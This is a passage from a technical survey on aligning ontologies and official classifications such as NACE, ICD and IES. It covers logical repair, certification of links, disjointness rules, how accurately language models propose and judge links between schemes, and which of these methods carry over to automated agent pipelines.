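In the NACE example, the smallest repair removes the statement that every construction firm in Rev. 2 is a construction firm in Rev. 2.1. The converse stays, and it is correct because the category only lost members when developers moved out. Another repair would remove both halves of the link between the two developer categories, even though that link is correct. A program that fixes one impossible category at a time might do this if the developer link had a lower confidence score. It would remove one half to fix the developer category in Rev. 2, then the other half to fix the one in Rev. 2.1.

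In the doctoral thesis *Alignment Incoherence in Ontology Matching*, Meilicke (2011) distinguishes such locally best repairs from the best repair overall, which is hard to compute. Meilicke also argues that incoherence always means that some link is incorrect, while Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau allow for a second cause, disagreement between the ontologies themselves. The NACE example fits both descriptions. The revisions disagree about developers, so "construction" can't mean the same in both, and the exact link is wrong even though neither revision contains a mistake.

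A repair can restore coherence and leave a wrong link partly in place. Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau show how LogMap handles the word "secretion" in two medical ontologies. In FMA, an ontology of anatomy, a secretion is a bodily substance, and smegma is one example. The US National Cancer Institute's ontology (NCI) has "cellular secretion", a biological process. NCI also lists smegma as a part of anatomy and has a rule that nothing is both a part of anatomy and a process. If a matcher equates the two secretions and the two entries for smegma, smegma must be both, so the combined ontologies imply that no smegma can exist.

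LogMap finds two minimal repairs. It can drop the statement that FMA's secretions are NCI's cellular secretions or the statement that FMA's smegma is NCI's smegma, and it drops whichever has the lower confidence. The link between the secretions is the wrong one. But even if LogMap drops the first statement, it keeps the reverse statement, that NCI's cellular secretions are FMA's secretions, which makes every process of cellular secretion a bodily substance. Nothing in the published example contradicts this, so LogMap makes no further repairs.

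Careful human work doesn't prevent incoherence. Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau took the links between three large medical ontologies from the Unified Medical Language System, whose editors maintain them, and ran LogMap's repair on them:

| Ontologies | Links | Impossible categories | Links left after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMA and NCI | 3,024 | 655 | 96% |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 9,072 | 6,179 | 89% |
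| SNOMED CT and NCI | 19,622 | 20,944 | 93% |

One wrong link can make many categories impossible, because every category below an impossible one is impossible too. The program could therefore fix thousands of these categories while keeping about nine in ten links, including those it had weakened.

Meilicke (2009), in *The Relevance of Reasoning and Alignment Incoherence in Ontology Matching*, reports a similar proportion for matchers in a 2008 competition, where on average about 15% of the links in an alignment of conference ontologies had to be removed for logical reasons. In earlier experiments with several matchers, automatic repair had raised the share of correct links by 2% to 19%. When people revised the alignments themselves, using a reasoner (a program that derives what a set of statements implies) reduced their effort to about 40% of that needed for a fully manual revision.

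### Review, certification and a reasoner

*From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (Rovai, November 2026) measured what human review and logical checks each contribute. The study linked the Information Exchange Standard (IES), which the British government developed for sharing data between departments, to thirteen ontologies for buildings, energy, emergencies and other subjects. One ontology shared no categories with IES, which left twelve pairs to test.

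The pipeline stores each link as a row in a table that follows SSSOM, a standard format for sharing links between ontologies. A row records the two categories, the type of link, and whether the matcher or the reviewer proposed it. The types come from SKOS, a web standard for describing vocabularies. Rovai turns them into logical statements as follows:

| SKOS link from A to B | Meaning | Statement given to the reasoner |
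| --- | --- | --- |
| exactMatch | A and B are the same | Every A is a B, and every B is an A |
| broadMatch | B is broader | Every A is a B |
| narrowMatch | B is narrower | Every B is an A |
| closeMatch, relatedMatch | A and B are similar or associated | None |

The matcher proposed 90 links. A reviewer read the definitions, rejected seven of the links and added eleven that comparing names couldn't find. Five of the seven rejected links joined homonyms. In IES, for example, "state" means a stage in a thing's existence, but in another ontology it means whether a device is on or off.

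The next stage, which Rovai calls certification, is automatic. For a link from A to B, the program does the following:

1. It lists every category above A in A's own hierarchy and translates those that have links into the other ontology.
2. It lists every category above B and keeps those that some link points to.
3. It compares the two lists. If they are identical, they support an exact link. If B's list contains all of A's and more, they support only a link to a narrower B. If A's list contains all of B's and more, they support only a link to a broader B. Otherwise, the two categories count as merely related.
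4. If the proposed link is stronger than the lists support, the program downgrades it.

Suppose one scheme puts scrapyards directly under waste plants, while another puts them under recycling plants, which are a kind of waste plant. Both schemes have all three categories, and a matcher links each one to its namesake as exact. Merging the schemes would then force the first scheme's scrapyards under its own recycling plants, which breaks conservativity. In certification, the first scheme lists only waste plants above scrapyards, while the second also lists recycling plants. The program therefore treats the second scheme's scrapyards as the narrower category, which removes the unwanted relation. This choice is cautious and doesn't establish that the two categories differ, because whoever wrote the first scheme may not have thought of putting scrapyards under recycling.

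If neither list contains anything to compare, the program leaves the link unchanged and marks it untested. It never strengthens a link. It downgraded 56 of the matcher's 90 links, and 35 of the 94 that remained after review.

Finally, a reasoner called HermiT merges the two ontologies and looks for impossible categories and new subclass relations. Rovai ran this test with and without the earlier stages. The table adds up the results for all pairs, leaving out categories that were already impossible in their own ontology:

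| Links in the merge | New subclass relations | Newly impossible categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight from the matcher | 526 | 97 |
| Certified only | 0 | 57 |
| Reviewed only | 73 | 89 |
| Reviewed and certified | 0 | 52 |

Certification alone removed all 526 conservativity violations. Rovai expected this because certification keeps only relations that both hierarchies support, and the reasoner confirmed it independently. Certification also reduced the number of impossible categories, but both incoherent pairs remained incoherent. Review alone left 73 violations across five pairs, since a reviewer reading two matching definitions can't easily see what an exact link implies elsewhere in the hierarchy. With both stages, eleven of the twelve pairs passed.

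Review was necessary because certification can miss wrong links, such as one between two categories called "element". In IES, an element is a very general category that includes whole buildings. In BOT, an ontology that describes the layout of buildings, an element is a building component, and nothing can be both an element and a zone, such as a building or a storey. Equating the two categories therefore made IES's buildings both elements and zones. Certification kept the link because it compares only subclass relations and ignores rules against overlap. The reviewer rejected it because the definitions differ.

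The one pair that failed involved HQDM, a general data model behind Britain's plans for digital models of its infrastructure. HQDM's category "asset" is impossible in its own ontology, even without any links. The pipeline equated IES's "asset" with it, which made 52 IES categories impossible. Removing this link fixed all of them. Rovai suggests that certification should reject any link to a category that is already impossible, which a program could check by running the reasoner once on each ontology.

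### Alignments that pass alone and fail together

An organisation that uses IES as a common standard would load many alignments at once. Rovai therefore merged IES with three building ontologies and their three alignments, each of which had passed when tested alone. After the merge, nothing could belong to five of the categories in Brick, an ontology for building equipment and sensors: floor, storey, basement, parking level and rooftop.

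The cause was the word "floor". In IES, a floor is a structural component that people walk on. In Brick, it is a level of a building, the same thing as a storey. The reviewer had accepted the link between them, and certification had only weakened it. The contradiction arises in four steps:

1. The faulty link makes every Brick floor an IES floor.
2. An IES floor is a built entity, and the alignment with BOT makes every built entity an element.
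3. A Brick floor is also a storey, and the alignments make Brick's storeys BOT storeys, which are zones.
4. BOT's rule excludes anything that is both an element and a zone.

IES has no rules of this kind, so the wrong link contradicted nothing when IES was merged with Brick. The rule that exposed the link was in BOT, which was not part of that merge. An alignment that has passed every test can therefore fail when somebody connects another ontology, so the tests have to run again on the whole collection each time. Running them on the whole collection here took less than two seconds.

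After Rovai removed the faulty link, the three merged building ontologies passed both tests. They also implied 290 previously unstated subclass relations between the ontologies, for example that Brick's offices and kitchens are spaces in BOT. Rovai checked eight of these relations at random and found no errors, but with so small a sample, as many as 30% could still be wrong.

Changing the links could not repair another merge, which combined IES with seven more general ontologies. It was inconsistent even without links because the Open Energy Ontology and Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) contradict each other. BFO is an international standard for the most general categories, such as objects and processes, and the energy ontology contains its own copy of many of them. Rovai suspects that the copy comes from a different version of BFO, though the study didn't identify the conflicting statements.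 The merge passed both tests when either ontology was left out. The reasoner took more than seven minutes on one of these smaller merges, so repeating the tests after every change can be slow.

### Searching for the direction of a link

An earlier method had produced an alignment for HQDM that passed logical testing. In *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, Rovai (August 2026) started with 13 hand-picked links between IES and HQDM, ten between categories and three between properties. Treating every link as an equivalence produced a consistent merge, which many software pipelines would accept. But the merge also made it impossible for 100 IES categories, including "witness" and "customer", to have any members, and it imposed 218 new subclass relations on IES's own categories.

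Rovai's remedy, orientation search, keeps the links and looks for the strongest direction each can safely have. For a link between A and B, it first tests "every A is a B". If the reasoner finds a newly impossible category or a new subclass relation, the search replaces B with the category above it and tries again. After going through all the links, it tests "every B is an A" for each link that still points to its original B. If that also passes, the two categories are equivalent. The search took about 35 runs of the reasoner and about two minutes.

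Five of the ten category links became equivalences, as did all three property links. Four category links stayed one-way, and one now points to a broader category. The merge passed both tests. The search also records why it rejects each direction that fails, which shows where the two standards disagree. For example, HQDM counts activities as individuals, while IES keeps events separate from entities, so HQDM's "individual" and IES's "entity" are not equivalent despite seeming to match. Making every HQDM individual an IES entity would add 104 relations to IES, such as "every arrest is an entity".

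Weakening a link doesn't help if it points to the wrong part of the hierarchy. Rovai also linked IES to BFO, where a natural match for IES's "entity" is "material entity". That link was harmless alone, but together with three other links it made 101 IES categories impossible. Weakening it to hold in only one direction still left 100 of them impossible. Linking "entity" to BFO's "history", the sum of everything that happens to an object, solved the problem completely, because IES describes things as extended in time. Rovai chose "history" by hand. Orientation search couldn't have found it, since the search only moves upwards from a category and "history" is on another branch.

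Two alignments can pass both tests and still disagree, and the tests can't show which is right. When Rovai gave LogMap's repair tool the ten category links, the tool returned a logically safe alignment by making every link one-way, from HQDM to IES. That alignment includes the statement that every HQDM individual is an IES entity, which orientation search had rejected. The alignment passed because LogMap had removed the opposite statements that would have exposed the conflict, and because IES has no rule that an event can't be an entity.

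Another example is the word "event", which in IES means something that takes time and has participants, but in HQDM means an instant that marks a boundary. The HQDM counterpart of an IES event is "activity", which orientation search used because the person who chose the links had selected it. The automatic pipeline of November 2026 equated the two events instead, and neither certification nor the reasoner detected the error.

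### When the reasoner has nothing to contradict

A reasoner can show that a category is impossible only if some statement rules something out, usually a disjointness statement, meaning a statement that two categories have no members in common. In *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models*, Crum, De Santis and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of 1,275 ontologies in which only 97 included any disjointness statements. They suggest that ontology builders leave them out because it seems too obvious to mention that, say, no fish is a mammal.

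IES has no disjointness statements, and neither do three of the thirteen ontologies that Rovai linked to it. For those three pairs, the absence of impossible categories is weak evidence that the links are right. Meilicke made a similar point in 2009 about the ontologies that researchers used to test matchers. Many were plain hierarchies, and some were converted automatically from thesauri and web directories.

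Official classifications have much the same form. They arrange codes in a tree and usually explain what a category excludes in notes for human readers, which a reasoner can't use. None of these studies counted disjointness statements in official classifications, but two social science thesauri, STW and TheSoz, are a close comparison. Solimando and colleagues tested a set of links between them that people had checked by hand. The links were coherent, so they would have passed a test for coherence alone, yet they caused 42,045 violations of conservativity.

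To repair these violations, Solimando and colleagues treat two categories in the same ontology as disjoint if neither is a kind of the other and they have no subcategory in common. Each violation then makes some category impossible, so LogMap's ordinary repair can deal with it. For the thesauri, this cleared every violation of the kind it targeted but removed 48% of the one-way links, which is a lot to lose from a set that had been checked. Solimando and colleagues also discuss other researchers who see such violations as a sign that the original hierarchy is incomplete, and who add the missing relation instead of removing the link. That could suit a thesaurus with gaps, but a ministry can't add relations to another institution's legally binding scheme.

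For industry codes, the assumption of disjointness is easier to defend. A statistical office normally gives each firm or establishment one main industry, so different categories at the same level can't share members. A program could add this rule to NACE automatically. For other schemes, Crum and colleagues propose using a language model to identify which categories exclude each other. They found that open models could do this reliably with good prompts for DBpedia, a general ontology based on Wikipedia. But they avoided specialised ontologies, where the answer depends on the author's purposes. For instance, one well-known ontology treats events and objects as disjoint, and another doesn't. A model that relies on common sense could therefore add a boundary that the institution doesn't draw.

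Even with complete disjointness rules, a wrong alignment can pass if it is consistently wrong. Suppose a program links each code in division 38 of NACE Rev. 2 to the same code in Rev. 2.1, wherever both exist. Code 38.21 then matches 38.21, and its parent group, 38.2, matches 38.2. Because the digits determine each code's place in the tree, certification finds identical lists, and the reasoner finds no impossible categories and no new subclass relations. Yet the alignment equates waste treatment and disposal in Rev. 2 with materials recovery in Rev. 2.1.

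The error would show up if a matcher also linked the two categories called "materials recovery", 38.3 in Rev. 2 and 38.21 in Rev. 2.1. Categories 38.21 and 38.3 of Rev. 2 would then both be linked to 38.21 of Rev. 2.1, so they would have to be the same, although the rules keep them separate. The reasoner would report the conflict, but someone would still have to read the definitions to find out that the link between the matching codes was the wrong one.

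## How accurately language models link two schemes

Finding a wrong link that a reasoner misses requires comparing what the two categories mean. Language models can do this cheaply. Lushnei and colleagues paid between one and four US cents per 1,000 links with most of their models. Researchers have tested models both at proposing links between schemes and at judging links that a person or another program has proposed.

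Both jobs are easier than recalling a code, because the model is given the category names. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, reports that six leading models gave invented or wrong official codes for 80% to 100% of job titles when they had to answer from memory. The researchers instead had a model link the job sites' own categories to the official schemes. Each advertisement inherits its category's link, so the task took thousands of decisions instead of hundreds of millions, but one wrong link miscodes every advertisement in the category.

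### Where names carry most of the meaning

Ma and colleagues had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters link the 570 Danish occupation codes of 1988 to the 559 codes of 2008. The models saw only the titles of the occupations. The method has two rounds:

1. The model compares an old title with every new one and rates each pair on a five-point scale, from "extremely similar" to "not similar at all". For the full lists, that makes 318,630 pairs.
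2. The model sees the new titles that it rated extremely or very similar and has to choose one. If there are none, the old code gets no match.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues also used embeddings, linking each old title to the new title with the most similar list of numbers. They scored all the results against the 332 pairs that Statistics Denmark has published:

| Method | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 70.0% |
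| Gemma-2 (9 billion) | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 61.3% |
| Embeddings | 57.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 40.6% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice between a language model and embeddings. The models often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at most 0.56 for any two of them, so a person reviewing every disagreement would have a lot to check. These models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but nobody has published that test.

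Language models help most when two schemes use different words for the same thing. ICD-9-CM has a code for "ornithosis with pneumonia", which corresponds to "*Chlamydia psittaci* infection" in ICD-10-CM. Purja Pun, Obst and colleagues (2026), in *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system*, found that embeddings of the official names didn't place the right match among the top 100. They found the match by combining two embeddings for each code, one of a short description written by a small language model and one of the code's place in the hierarchy.

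The method was tested on three chapters of the disease classification (infections, respiratory diseases and digestive diseases), linking ICD-9-CM with ICD-10-CM, and the Australian version of ICD-10 with ICD-11, in both directions. With descriptions by Qwen3-8B, the average share of codes with a correct match rose from 71.0% to 77.6%. The best result was 88%, for digestive diseases from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, and the worst was 70%, for digestive diseases from ICD-11 to the Australian version.

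For a comparison with methods that don't use language models, the best source is the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, a yearly contest in which matchers work on the same tasks. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, report on 20 systems. One of them, Agent-OM, uses language-model agents to look up each category's name, description and neighbours, search for candidates and check the matches. As Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025), in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, explain, cost determined the model: GPT-4o for small tasks and Llama-3-8b for the large medical ones. The table compares Agent-OM's F1 with that of the standard version of LogMap, which uses no language model:

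| Task | Agent-OM's model | Agent-OM | LogMap | Best system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human and mouse anatomy | GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 (Matcha) |
| Organising conferences | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 (ALIN) |
| Circular economy | GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 (LogMap) |
| Digital humanities | GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 (Matcha) |
| Archaeology in four languages | GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.33 (Agent-OM) |
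| Diseases | Llama-3-8b | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.91 (LogMap-Bio) |
| Cancers | Llama-3-8b | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.78 (LogMapLLM) |

Agent-OM beat LogMap on two of the seven tasks. Its poor results on diseases and cancers reflect the limits of Llama-3-8b more than those of language models in general, since LogMapLLM, which adds a Gemini model to LogMap, came first on cancers and almost tied for first on diseases.

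The anatomy scores are high partly because the task is easy. A program that linked only identical names found 62% of the correct links, and almost none of its links were wrong. Of the correct links between different names, Agent-OM found 70% and LogMap 60%. The archaeology task shows a clearer benefit from using a language model, because matching names across languages requires translation. Agent-OM was the only system to find any correct links between the French and Italian vocabularies.

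On the circular economy task, which covers materials and recycling, about half of the links that Agent-OM and LogMap proposed were wrong. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that all four systems on this task wrongly linked some categories because their names shared a word, and that Agent-OM also made errors based on synonyms.

### Where one category corresponds to several

The Danish test doesn't show whether a model can find all the new codes for a category that splits, because it allows one match per code and its official scoring table gives only one new code for each old one. In a similar test on the Census Bureau's old code for gas and steam supply, a model that chose natural gas distribution would get full marks but leave out the pipeline workers. The Danish test also excludes the old codes that have no official link, which researchers most need help with.

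Purja Pun and colleagues faced the same problem with disease codes. When the official table links a code to several others, they count any one of them as correct. They also search only within the equivalent chapter and leave out codes whose match lies elsewhere, so a change like the move of property developers in NACE would not affect their score.

Part of their study tests differences in level of detail. Sometimes the closest match to a code was a broad category that the target scheme divides further. For example, ICD-9-CM has one code for typhoid fever, while ICD-10-CM has separate codes for typhoid meningitis, typhoid pneumonia and other forms. Qwen3-8B was then given the subcategories and had to choose one or reject them all. Adding up the published percentages gives 572 such cases. The model chose the correct subcategory in 312 and correctly rejected them all in 47, so it was right 63%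 of the time. A rule that always picks the subcategory with the closest embedding was right 50% of the time.

The model made some wrong links and missed some valid ones. It linked a diverticulum (a small pouch) of the appendix to diverticula of the colon, which is a different organ. It also rejected every option for gonococcal endophthalmitis, an infection inside the eye, although "other gonococcal eye infection" was a valid match. Some of the counted errors may be due to the official reference table. In 11 cases, the table links a digestive disease to a broad category, and the model was marked wrong in eight of them for choosing a subcategory.

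In a small pilot study, Purja Pun and colleagues let the program return several targets for each code, keeping every target whose embedding had a similarity above 0.90 to that of the original code. They measured the overlap between the program's targets and the official ones by dividing the number of codes in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was between 0.65 and 0.84, but the program found no target for 18% to 54% of the codes. The published averages must exclude those codes, because several are higher than would be possible if each unmatched code counted as zero.

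Product classifications show how common unequal categories can be. Manufacturers and retailers use several such schemes, and the 2025 contest tested five matchers on links between four of them. The reference alignments give the relation for each link: the same, broader, narrower or overlapping. A matcher had to get the relation right as well as the pair:

| Schemes | Links between equal categories | Best F1 |
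| --- | --- | --- |
| ETIM and eClass | 64% | 44% |
| eClass and GPC | 2% | 0.4% |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 1% | 0.6% |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 0.6% | 0.2% |

In the last three rows, most links join categories that only overlap. Even under a measure that gives partial credit, no matcher averaged more than 13% on the product schemes.

Agent-OM and LogMapLLM didn't enter this part of the contest, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done. But Qiang and colleagues say that Agent-OM looks only for one-to-one equivalences, and that when two categories are very similar it can't determine whether they are equal or one is narrower. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) reports that its models proposed good links for categories with similar names but had trouble choosing the relation and using the ontologies' structure. Anyone building a concordance table needs the relation, because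 it determines whether to rename, merge or split a category. None of these methods estimates weights.

### Judging links that already exist

Lushnei and colleagues sent a language model only the links that LogMap was unsure about, roughly 1,000 per task. The prompt gave the names of the two categories, any synonyms and one broader category for each, and asked whether the two meant the same thing. Two measures describe how well the model judged:

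- **Sensitivity** is the share of correct links that it accepts.
- **Specificity** is the share of wrong links that it rejects.

A model that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so neither number is enough alone. Youden's index combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The best of the models tested on all nine tasks was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2025. The last two columns give the F1 of the whole alignment:

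| Ontologies | Sensitivity | Specificity | LogMap alone | With Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse and human anatomy | 95% | 74% | 0.880 | 0.898 |
| NCI and DOID (diseases) | 85% | 70% | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| OMIM and ORDO (genetic and rare diseases) | 94% | 88% | 0.592 | 0.626 |
| SNOMED CT and FMA (body parts) | 88% | 67% | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI (cancers) | 84% | 59% | 0.691 | 0.701 |
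| SNOMED CT and NCI (drugs) | 85% | 67% | 0.711 | 0.719 |
| FMA and NCI | 76% | 68% | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 48% | 85% | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 85% | 76% | 0.743 | 0.751 |
| Average | 82% | 73% | 0.737 | 0.749 |

Gemini classified the uncertain links much better than LogMap, with an average J of 0.55 compared with 0.09. The full alignments improved only slightly because Gemini was given a small part of each one and couldn't add links that LogMap had never proposed. Between FMA and SNOMED CT, Gemini rejected more than half of the correct links it was given and made the alignment worse.

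Weaker models tended to accept too many wrong links. On the anatomy task, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 99% of the correct links but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 74% of the wrong ones, so later models may well do better still. Model size was a poor predictor of accuracy. Qwen3-8B, running on a laptop, had a J of 0.59, while Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had 0.35.

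For comparison, Lushnei and colleagues simulated human experts who make random errors at a fixed rate. An expert with an error rate of *e* has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1 − *e*, so J = 1 − 2*e*. Gemini's average J of 0.55 corresponds to an error rate of about 22%. In the full alignments, Gemini performed much like the simulated expert with a 20% error rate.

Lushnei and colleagues found that LogMap did better with an expert than without one, even when the expert was wrong 30% of the time. The 2025 contest simulated experts in the same way but found no such gain on its anatomy task, where LogMap scored 0.880 without an expert, 0.912 with a perfect one, 0.881 with one who was wrong 20% of the time and 0.873 with one who was wrong 30% of the time. Only about a quarter of the links LogMap sent to the expert were correct, so even at an error rate of 20%, just 57% of the links the expert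 approved were right.

Real mistakes are less random than simulated ones, since a judge who misunderstands a term is likely to get every link involving it wrong. This happened in a project for OHDSI, an international network that converts health records to a common format. *LLMs can support automated mapping of ICD to SNOMED concepts* (Dymshyts, Ostropolets and Schuemie, 2026) describes using OpenAI's o3 model to check 715 existing links from the mental health chapter of ICD-10-CM to SNOMED CT. The model classified each target as equal, more general, more specific, both more general and more specific in different respects, or wrong. When the model was unsure, the program repeated the question, and did so a second time if the first two answers differed.

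The program labelled 510 links (71%) as equal, 154 as more general, 45 as more specific, four as both and seven as wrong. It left six for a person. These counts add up to 726, but there were only 715 links, so some probably count twice. A medical reviewer corrected 17 labels, all for substance use, where the model had confused harmful use, abuse and disorders related to use. The stated "automation rate" of 97.6% matches the share of labels the reviewer left unchanged (698 of 715).

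That is a better result than in the other studies, but the program's rules make some categories look equal when they aren't. Before comparing names, the program removes words such as "other", "unspecified" and "not elsewhere classified". "Other inherited spinal muscular atrophy" becomes "inherited spinal muscular atrophy", although the original category excludes a type that has its own code. In the example that Dymshyts and colleagues publish, o3 classified the SNOMED category as more general twice and as equal once. The final label is "equal", even though the program was supposed to follow the majority.

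Neither study gave the model the notes listing what each category includes and excludes. Without those notes in the prompt, a model couldn't detect that a category's scope had changed while its name stayed the same, as happened with "Construction" in NACE.

### Where units, dates and codes decide

*Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (Monka, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of matching vehicles between catalogues at the engineering company Bosch. A catalogue entry is similar to a category in an official scheme because it has a name, codes and properties that define what it covers. For example, one catalogue lists a Panda 141 with an engine of 1,000 cubic centimetres, built between 1991 and 1996. The other lists a Fiat Panda 141 with a 1.0-litre engine and a build date of 20 August 1993. To match them, a program has to convert the units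 and check that the date falls within the range.

The method, constraint-guided mapping, does this before the language model makes a choice:

1. Fixed rules remove every target with the wrong engine size, engine code, model generation or date.
2. If no target is left, the program drops rules one at a time, in order of priority, until some remain.
3. The program ranks the remaining targets by how similar their text is to the source entry.
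4. The language model chooses from the top of the list or declines to choose. The program discards any answer that isn't on the list.

Monka and colleagues built a test with about 12,000 targets in which the entry with the most similar text is always wrong. In one case, the source is an "Astra 2.0" with engine code B4D. The correct target, "Opel Astra Hatchback (B4D)", has a text similarity of only 0.34, while "Astra 2.0 (EP6)" has 0.75 but the wrong engine. The table gives the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini found exactly the right set of targets, with 50 cases of each kind:

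| What decides the match | Model alone | With constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A property hidden in another field | 4% | 42% |
| Different units | 2% | 70% |
| A version or identifier | 2% | 56% |
| Different levels of detail, such as a year range and a date | 4% | 72% |
| All of these mixed | 0% | 42% |

Without the rules, the model chose from a short list of entries with similar text, and the right one was usually missing, so these results don't mean that it can't convert cubic centimetres to litres. The missing entries also explain why a larger model didn't help. Only about 10% of the answers that GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions gave without the rules satisfied them. With the rules, all of the answers did by design, but that doesn't make them correct. In a separate series of tests, converting the units without removing any targets lowered F1 from 0.32 to 0.08, and adding the filter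 raised it to 0.66.

Monka and colleagues call the test a stress test, so the 0% to 4% isn't an error rate for ordinary data. On one car maker's real catalogue, the unconstrained model had an F1 of 0.21 and the full method had 0.63. The full method averaged 0.70 across seven makers, but it missed a correct target for a third of the vehicles.

The rules can also introduce errors. Some codes in Bosch's source catalogues belong to different vehicles in the target catalogue. These are homonyms, like 3821, so a rule that requires equal codes keeps the wrong vehicles and removes the right one. Because some targets remain, the program does not drop the rule. Monka and colleagues therefore made it also drop rules when even the best remaining target has text very different from the source's.

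Language models can help write the rules for linking two schemes, but someone has to test those rules on known matches. The models usually identified the right properties to compare but made mistakes in converting them. For one car maker, the model left out the conversion from cubic centimetres to litres. For another, the engine code had worked in every case until the model added a substitution, after which it worked in only 10% of cases.

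### Whether the models had already seen the answers

Most of the reference tables in these studies are public, so a model may have seen them during training. Its score would then partly reflect memory, and it would do worse on two schemes that nobody has linked before.

Lushnei and colleagues tested for memorisation on one of the disease tasks by giving the model only the identifiers of two categories and asking whether the categories were equivalent. The answer file lists pairs of identifiers, so a model that had memorised it should have done well. J was about 0.01, no better than guessing. The model probably hadn't memorised the file, but it could still have learned the same pairs by name from medical dictionaries and websites. Lushnei and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out and call for new tasks with hidden answers.

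The results of Purja Pun and colleagues allow a rough check on how much the model relies on memorised links. Official tables between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM are public, but the researchers had to build the table between the Australian version and ICD-11 by combining two others. The language model's descriptions and choices raised accuracy over embeddings of the official names by about 8 percentage points for the first pair and 5.5 points for the second. Memorisation may explain some of the difference between these gains, but so may errors in the combined table. The gain for the second pair suggests that the model contributes more than memorised links, although it could have seen the two tables that were combined.

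## Which methods transfer to agent pipelines

Statistical offices and ontology projects developed these methods for people who have past data, the original forms and time to ask a colleague, whereas an agent may have only a single file and a few seconds. A method transfers only if the agent, or the program around it, has what the method requires.

### Verdicts on seven methods

In the last column, "measured" means that researchers have tested the method on real data. They tested it in offices and ontology projects, not with agents given a file in the wrong scheme, so every verdict also rests partly on argument.

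| Method | What it needs | Does an agent have it? | Verdict | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validity check | A list of valid codes and a varied batch of records | The list, yes; the batch, not always | Transfers for large files, not for single records | Argument, plus counts of shared codes |
| Frequency test | Earlier files, or typical shares under each scheme | Only if similar files arrive regularly | Transfers with changes | Measured for jumps over time; argument for a single file |
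| Dual coding | Original descriptions, both sets of definitions, and coders | Sometimes, with a model as the coder | Transfers with changes | Measured for human coders; argument for models |
| Weighted table | A known source scheme, and weights that suit the population | Yes, if someone has declared the scheme | Transfers for totals, not for single records | Arithmetic |
| Multiple imputation | A sample with both codes, and details about each record | Rarely, unless an office supplies the imputed codes | Transfers for estimates, not for single records | Measured on census data; argument for agents |
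| Logical repair | A rich hierarchy, with rules about which categories exclude each other | Rarely, for official schemes | Transfers with changes | Measured on ontologies; argument for official codes |
| Typed links | Published definitions and a reviewer | The definitions, usually; the reviewer, sometimes | Transfers | Measured on ontologies; argument for official codes |

Agents often handle one record at a time, for example when they process accident reports as they arrive. Validity checks and frequency tests reveal little about a single code, but a pipeline can tally the codes from each sender and test the tally as it grows. This doesn't protect the first few decisions, because the tally is still too small to reveal much.

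Dual coding needs the most adaptation. A national office has to pay staff to recode its records. A language model can recode a few hundred descriptions cheaply, but the disagreements then include its own mistakes. If the model miscodes 10% of records even under the right scheme, about 30 disagreements in 300 records are normal. Thirty disagreements would suggest a mismatch if they were all in one category, such as waste treatment, rather than spread over many.

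Semantic override could also hide the mismatch. If a model receives the NACE Rev. 2.1 definitions but still applies the older meaning of code 38.21, it will agree with a file coded in Rev. 2. Replacing the codes with neutral identifiers should reduce this risk, and people can measure the remaining risk by coding some of the records themselves.

An agent can treat disagreement among a record's five imputed codes as a warning and refuse to act on that record. Weighted tables and multiple imputation don't determine which code a single record should have.

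To use logical repair, a program would first have to add the disjointness rules that official schemes lack, then repeat its tests each time it loaded another table.

Typed links need the least adaptation, because some offices already publish them. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note on the ISIC, Rev. 4* (2024) describes the official table linking ISIC Rev. 4 to Rev. 5. Each entry gives the type of change and, where the content changed, describes the difference. A program can use the type to avoid treating a split category as one that only changed its code.

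Whether a person is available to review doubtful cases depends on how independently the agent works. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades agents from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, people design the pipeline and the agent carries out parts of it. At level 3, the agent designs the pipeline under human supervision. Supervision ends at level 4, where a pipeline can still stop at a doubtful case but has nobody to resolve it.

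### A program that checks the model's proposals

Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues (2026), in *Schemas That Hold*, built a pipeline that loads folders of scientific tables into a database. It works as follows:

1. Ordinary code measures the files. It records, for instance, which columns could serve as unique identifiers and which values in one file also occur in another.
2. A language model proposes a design for the database and cites those measurements in support of its main choices.
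3. A program tests the proposal with 39 types of check. Another model call suggests edits for small faults, and the program keeps an edit only if fewer checks fail. Larger faults go back to the first model for one new attempt.
4. Once every check passes, a further model call looks for problems of meaning, such as whether an empty cell means "missing" or "not applicable".
5. A person approves the design and later the load. The program sets aside any rows it can't place and records the reason.

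The models never read the full data or write a value. Gemini 3.1 Pro designs the database, and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite does the other model tasks.

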